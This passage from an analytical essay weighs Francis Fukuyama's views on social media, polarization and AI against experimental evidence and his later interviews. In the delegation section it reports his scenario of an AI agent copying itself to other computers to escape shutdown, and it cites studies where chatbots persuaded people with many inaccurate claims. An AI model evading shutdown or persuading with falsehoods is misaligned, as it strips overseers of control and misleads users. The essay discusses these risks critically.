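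Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, suspected those changes had been too blunt, since a chronological feed still contains plenty of hostile posts. They used a language model to look for political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. About one post in ten met that threshold.

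The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved the hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party before and after the experiment, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

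People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to roughly three years of growing hostility between American parties. But the estimates are uncertain. The plausible range for the reduced feed runs from 0.15 degrees, which is almost nothing, to about four.

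The same experiment partly supports Rundle. When participants rated their emotions while scrolling, those shown fewer hostile posts were about five points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those shown more were about five points angrier. But by the end of the study, the researchers found no significant difference in the emotions people recalled from the week, so the effect probably faded quickly. The posts were also political and not aimed at anyone in particular, and a personal insult might hurt more.

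Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, randomly assigning 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Two algorithms favoured posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of those also pushed down insults and outrage. A third showed posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans, a fourth showed posts that broke political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

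Taken together, the new feeds reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the population to roughly the 51st percentile. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers could only change feeds on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones. A platform that made the change itself might get a larger effect.

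These results don't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Someone can feel two degrees warmer towards Republicans and still be wrong about who won an election. Stray and colleagues also measured knowledge of the news, and found no effect when they combined the results for the five algorithms. This finding is the most relevant to Fukuyama's claim, and it doesn't support it. It isn't strong evidence against the claim either, because four of the five algorithms were meant to reduce hostility, so the combined result could hide a modest gain in knowledge from the one that added news.

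There is better evidence that people learn political views from those they choose to follow. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 American elections in which young adults received incentives to follow five video creators matched to their interests. Those who followed progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged and moved left on policy. Another group followed non-political creators, which helped the researchers separate the effect of the politics from that of spending more time online. This result fits Fukuyama's worry about unlimited channels better than his worry about algorithms, though moving left on policy is a change of opinion and not necessarily a factual mistake.

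Averages can also miss the few people who matter most. Stray and colleagues cite growing evidence that most users rarely come across misleading or untrustworthy material. If a platform persuaded one user in a thousand that an election was stolen, an experiment with 9,386 people would include about nine of them, far too few to notice. In a country with 200 million users, there would be 200,000, many more than stormed the Capitol.

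Short experiments have a deeper limitation because both groups live in the same society. A researcher can change one woman's feed for six months, but her friends still have their old feeds, and politicians still write the kind of posts that the old algorithm rewards. If platforms helped to close her town's newspaper, or led a generation of politicians to communicate in insults, that harm affects both groups equally and does not show up in a comparison between them. The small effects suggest that changing the feed now would not repair much within a few months, but they do not show that platforms have done little over twenty years.

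The First Things reviewer proposes a slow change of this kind. In this view, liberal societies owed their shared facts to print, not to a scientific culture. Print demanded literary skill, which kept the number of participants small and their norms similar. Television and the internet required less skill, and the shared norms weakened. The reviewer accuses Fukuyama of nostalgia for a media order that cannot return.

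If that is right, Fukuyama's remedies address the wrong problem, since neither antitrust nor middleware would make publishing hard again. But the history doesn't fit this explanation very neatly. Europeans had the printing press throughout the wars of religion and used it to attack one another's faith. Fukuyama also describes the old order too favorably when he says, in the passage that First Things quotes, that conspiracy theories like Joseph McCarthy's were "generally exiled". McCarthy was a United States senator, and newspapers put his accusations on their front pages.

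## How far the book anticipates Fukuyama's claims about AI

*Liberalism and Its Discontents* came out eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Fukuyama has since said enough about AI to compare with the book. His remarks on fakes, trust and powerful owners continue the book's argument, usually more gloomily. His fear that people will hand too much authority to machines comes mainly from his work on armies and bureaucracies.

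### Fakes and the evidence behind facts

Fukuyama's claims about AI come closest to the book in *Democracy and the AI Revolution*, a conversation with Mathilde Fasting of the Norwegian think tank Civita that American Purpose published on 1 August 2023. He said the internet had removed the "hierarchical structures that certified and verified the quality of information" and thought AI might worsen the resulting disagreement about facts. He was applying the book's idea of a hierarchy of factual truths to AI.

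AI also threatens that hierarchy because a deepfake, meaning a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of something that did not happen, can mislead the court itself. The book describes a different problem, in which people ignore courts and newspapers and believe something they found online. Fukuyama's example of a deepfake was a photograph offered as evidence. If anyone can fake one, even an honest and independent judge may have no good way to tell whether a photograph is genuine. A jury may believe a false photograph, and a guilty defendant can claim that a genuine one is false.

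Fukuyama proposed using AI to certify where a digital file came from, rather than banning the technology. *Reckoning with AI Agents* describes some progress on standards for cryptographically signing images and video, but nothing comparable for text. A signature can show which camera took a photograph and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether someone staged the scene. Somebody must also decide whose signatures to trust, so the method still needs reliable institutions.

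By late June 2025, Fukuyama thought the damage was well under way. In *Francis Fukuyama on War in the Middle East*, he told Mounk that about half the videos in his Instagram feed were deepfakes. They showed pickup trucks running over police officers, cruise ships colliding and tsunamis sweeping tourists off beaches. He admitted that the algorithm was probably giving him more of what he had already watched. Because he also called the videos "obviously fake", they are evidence that such material is common, but not that it deceives people.

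### Populism and media owners

By 2025, Fukuyama was blaming technology for much more than he had in the book. In "It's the Internet, Stupid", an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, he named the internet as the main cause of the worldwide rise of populism. The book had put most of the blame for liberalism's troubles on neoliberalism and identity politics. As late as 2023, he told Fasting there was "no question" that the gap between people with and without higher education fuelled much of the populism around the world.

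Fukuyama changed his mind largely because the older explanations did not seem to show why populism rose when it did in such different countries. The argument is reasonable, but smartphones reached most of those countries at about the same time, so almost any change after 2010 will appear to follow them. The experiments with social media feeds found small effects, but they could not measure slow changes across a whole society.

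In 2025, Fukuyama also applied the book's concern about media-owning oligarchs in Italy and Hungary to the United States. He was worried about Elon Musk, who owned X, and Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, whose family took control of the broadcaster CBS that August.

One could object that online media are too fragmented for any owner to dominate. A viewer who distrusts CBS can choose among thousands of podcasts, so an American Berlusconi would find it hard to control most of what voters see. This objection is less convincing for X, where one company ranks the posts of many independent people. Fukuyama told Fasting that after Musk took over, he saw less pro-Ukrainian material and more sympathy for Russia. That was one user's impression, but it shows how an owner could influence a debate without silencing anyone.

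AI has made Fukuyama more pessimistic about antitrust as a remedy. In the summer of 2026, he told Mounk that AI rewards scale and that most of the gains would go to the people at the top of the companies that build it. The American government broke up Standard Oil when industrial monopolies became too powerful, but he was not sure future governments would be strong enough to control the AI companies. The book's case for antitrust depends on governments having that strength.

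### Whether chatbots mislead people or correct them

AI could reduce disagreement about facts by restoring some of the gatekeeping that Fukuyama misses, although he expects it to make the disagreement worse. Social networks show each user a different selection of posts, whereas millions of people put the same questions to a handful of chatbots, which usually repeat what most experts think. Someone who asks a chatbot whether COVID vaccines work gets one answer with reasons, instead of the 10,000 conspiracy sites that Fukuyama imagined in 2022.

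Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found early support for this hope in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. So even people with strong motives to believe something can respond to evidence, at least when it addresses their own reasons.

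Costello and a larger group later tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026). In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. With its safety restrictions removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version produced very similar results. However, a corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, and the model became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information.

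Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 per cent. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked especially well. But when one version of GPT-4o received that instruction, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

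This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes evidence will drive out bad ideas. People did respond to what looked like evidence, but much of it was false, and it is hard to check dozens of claims during a conversation. The effect is probably smaller outside the laboratory, since the researchers recruited people for these conversations and chose what the models would argue. The experiments also used models that are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate or more persuasive.

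Together, the studies do not support a confident forecast in either direction. The same model can correct or create false beliefs depending on its instructions, so much depends on who writes them. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. If one change can alter what a chatbot tells all its users, Fukuyama's old worry about private power over speech applies at least as strongly to chatbots as to social networks.

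### The argument about delegation

Fukuyama's more drastic fears developed quickly in 2025. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, an interview with Joseph Walker, he mostly declined to speculate about AI, though he suspected that people would eventually let machines make life-and-death decisions. Walker released it on 31 July, but they must have recorded it earlier, because Fukuyama predicts that Donald Trump will drop Elon Musk, and the two had fallen out by early June.

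By late June, Fukuyama was much more worried about AI. He told Mounk that he had long avoided the subject but had begun to read about it seriously. He had never understood how AI could wipe out the human race, because it seemed that someone could always "hit a kill switch", but now he thought he could see how it might happen. He had also written an essay on the danger, which he turned into a short podcast, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*.

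The idea behind this change was almost thirty years old. In the late 1990s, when Silicon Valley was enthusiastic about organisations without bosses, Fukuyama and his RAND colleague Abe Shulsky studied whether the US Army could learn from Silicon Valley. He told Walker they found that the army had already learned to delegate after Vietnam, partly by borrowing from German military doctrine. Generals set broad aims and left the rest to junior officers, because a lieutenant attacking a village knows more about the situation there than a general 100 kilometres away. Toyota did something similar when it let any worker stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

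In a 2013 article, Fukuyama added a rule about how much authority to delegate, which is that it should depend on the ability of the people receiving it. The Federal Reserve can give its economists a lot of freedom, while airport security staff need simple rules. From these ideas and what he told Mounk, his argument about AI goes roughly as follows:

1. Every large organisation has to delegate, because the people closest to a problem often know most about it and can act fastest.
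2. Delegating authority means giving up some control. In a passage quoted by a reader at Persuasion, apparently from Fukuyama's essay, organisations must delegate, "but in doing so they risk losing control".
3. AI agents, which make decisions and act on a person's behalf, may soon know far more than any human subordinate. The usual reasons for delegating will then apply to them even more strongly.
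4. Nobody knows whether to trust these agents, because engineers do not write rules for everything they do. Fukuyama uses the common metaphor that developers grow them.
5. Companies and countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't, and he thinks the United States and China are both racing to build human-level AI first.
6. People will therefore give agents more and more authority before they know whether it is safe, and may not be able to take it back. An agent might already have copied itself to other computers when someone tries to switch it off.

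The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Fukuyama usually argues for more delegation, and he told Walker that Musk's attack on the federal bureaucracy was "180 degrees wrong" because officials already had too little freedom. By his 2013 rule, a very capable AI should have a lot of authority. But an economist at the Federal Reserve is trusted for more than her ability. Her colleagues understand her work, she could lose her career, and her superiors have a fair idea of what she wants. An AI agent could be much more capable than she is without giving anyone those reasons to trust it.

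Fukuyama exaggerates when he says that nobody controls how the most advanced AI systems learn. Developers choose the training data and which behaviour to reward, and they test the results. But they can't reliably predict from those choices what a system will do in a new situation, and that is enough for his argument.

The last step is more speculative. Fukuyama described an AI's escape as a scenario and relied heavily on warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He believed that one form of delegation was already happening in Ukraine, where drones could choose and destroy targets without a human decision. If he was right, armies have handed an important decision to machines, but they can still ground their drones.

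Fukuyama suggested a more ordinary way to lose control in his 2026 conversation with Mounk, when he worried about a generation that could do nothing without AI. Young people who grew up with satellite navigation often can't read a map, and he had forgotten much of his own programming since he started using Claude. Hospital staff who had forgotten how to work without an AI system might be afraid to shut it off, even if they had a working kill switch.

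### Why the book does not lead to this argument

Suppose that the managers of an electricity grid agree on all the relevant facts and never see a deepfake. They let an AI agent balance supply and demand because it reacts faster than they can. Later they also let it buy electricity, and eventually they let it choose which districts lose power in a shortage. Each step saves money. After ten years, nobody on the staff can do the work or explain why the agent cut off one district and spared another. The managers have lost control even though nobody lied to them or censored them.

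Conversely, a country could be full of fake videos and still leave every important decision to human officials. So someone could accept everything the book says about speech and reject the argument about delegation, or the reverse.

Fukuyama's old remedies, antitrust and middleware, would not help much either. They are meant to spread power over speech among more companies. But more AI companies might compete harder, and competition is one of his reasons for expecting people to delegate too much to AI. Breaking up a dominant AI company could therefore reduce its political power while making excessive delegation worse.

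The book's more general idea that nobody should hold great power without some check on it does apply to both. Fukuyama already extends it from governments to companies, and it is natural to extend it again to AI agents. However, the idea does not explain why people would willingly give power to a machine. Fukuyama needed his theory of organisations to explain that.

### Regulation and a slowdown

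In 2023, Fukuyama thought that regulating AI in only one country might not work. He told Fasting that if Europe or the United States restrained itself, China might pull ahead and use the technology against them. Without a global scheme, he said, "we're stuck in this competition". Two years later, he gave Mounk much the same reason for being pessimistic about controlling AI.

In a September 2026 essay about changing his mind on AI, Fukuyama supported regulation and a negotiated slowdown. This position goes well beyond the book, which preferred antitrust to direct regulation of private companies. A negotiated slowdown does address the difficulty he had seen in 2023, since two countries that slow down together need not lose ground to each other. But each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its promise.

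Fukuyama's comparison of nuclear weapons and biotechnology suggests how hard that would be. He told Fasting that governments can monitor nuclear programmes because making the fuel takes large industrial plants, whereas a gene-editing laboratory fits in a shipping container. He later pointed out to Mounk that AI needs big data centres. By his test, AI should be easier to monitor than biotechnology, at least while the most advanced systems need so much computing power. Inspectors would find it much harder, though, to learn what a company was doing inside a data centre than to find the data centre.

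Regulation also creates a problem for liberals. A reader commenting on AI policy at Persuasion worried that licences, government approval of models and emergency decisions could lead democracies to copy authoritarian states. Fukuyama's defence of liberalism gives him good reason to share that worry. A regulator that decides which AI systems people may use would have considerable influence over what they read, so it would need the same independence from politicians that he demands of courts.

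### His doubts about explosive growth

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay of 8 October 2025, Fukuyama doubted one dramatic prediction about AI, that it would raise growth in advanced economies from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 10 per cent or more. At 10 per cent, an economy would reach almost eleven times its original size in 25 years, and he thinks the world would run short of land, water and energy.

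He also denies that a lack of intelligence holds growth back. Engineers already know how to build a good municipal water system, but many poor cities don't have one because residents refuse to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, and armed gangs make money by reselling water. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have "no way of overcoming" them.

His argument about physical limits is weaker for rich countries. In 2026, he acknowledged to Mounk that most of the wealth in an economy like America's comes from people providing services at computers. An economy can produce more legal advice or software without using eleven times as much land. He also told Mounk that he expected AI to take many of these service jobs. He was less certain in another interview that year, Aarhus University's *Fukuyama* (2026), where he called inequality the greatest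 fear but said people should wait and see whether AI replaces workers or helps them.

These doubts seem to contradict his fear of losing control, but his argument about delegation may reconcile the two. It is hard to see how a superintelligent machine that can't defeat a gang selling water in Dhaka could defeat the American government, but it may not have to, because officials could already have given it the authority it needs. The gang would lose its income by giving up control of the water, whereas an army that fears falling behind its enemy may be eager to let a machine make its decisions.
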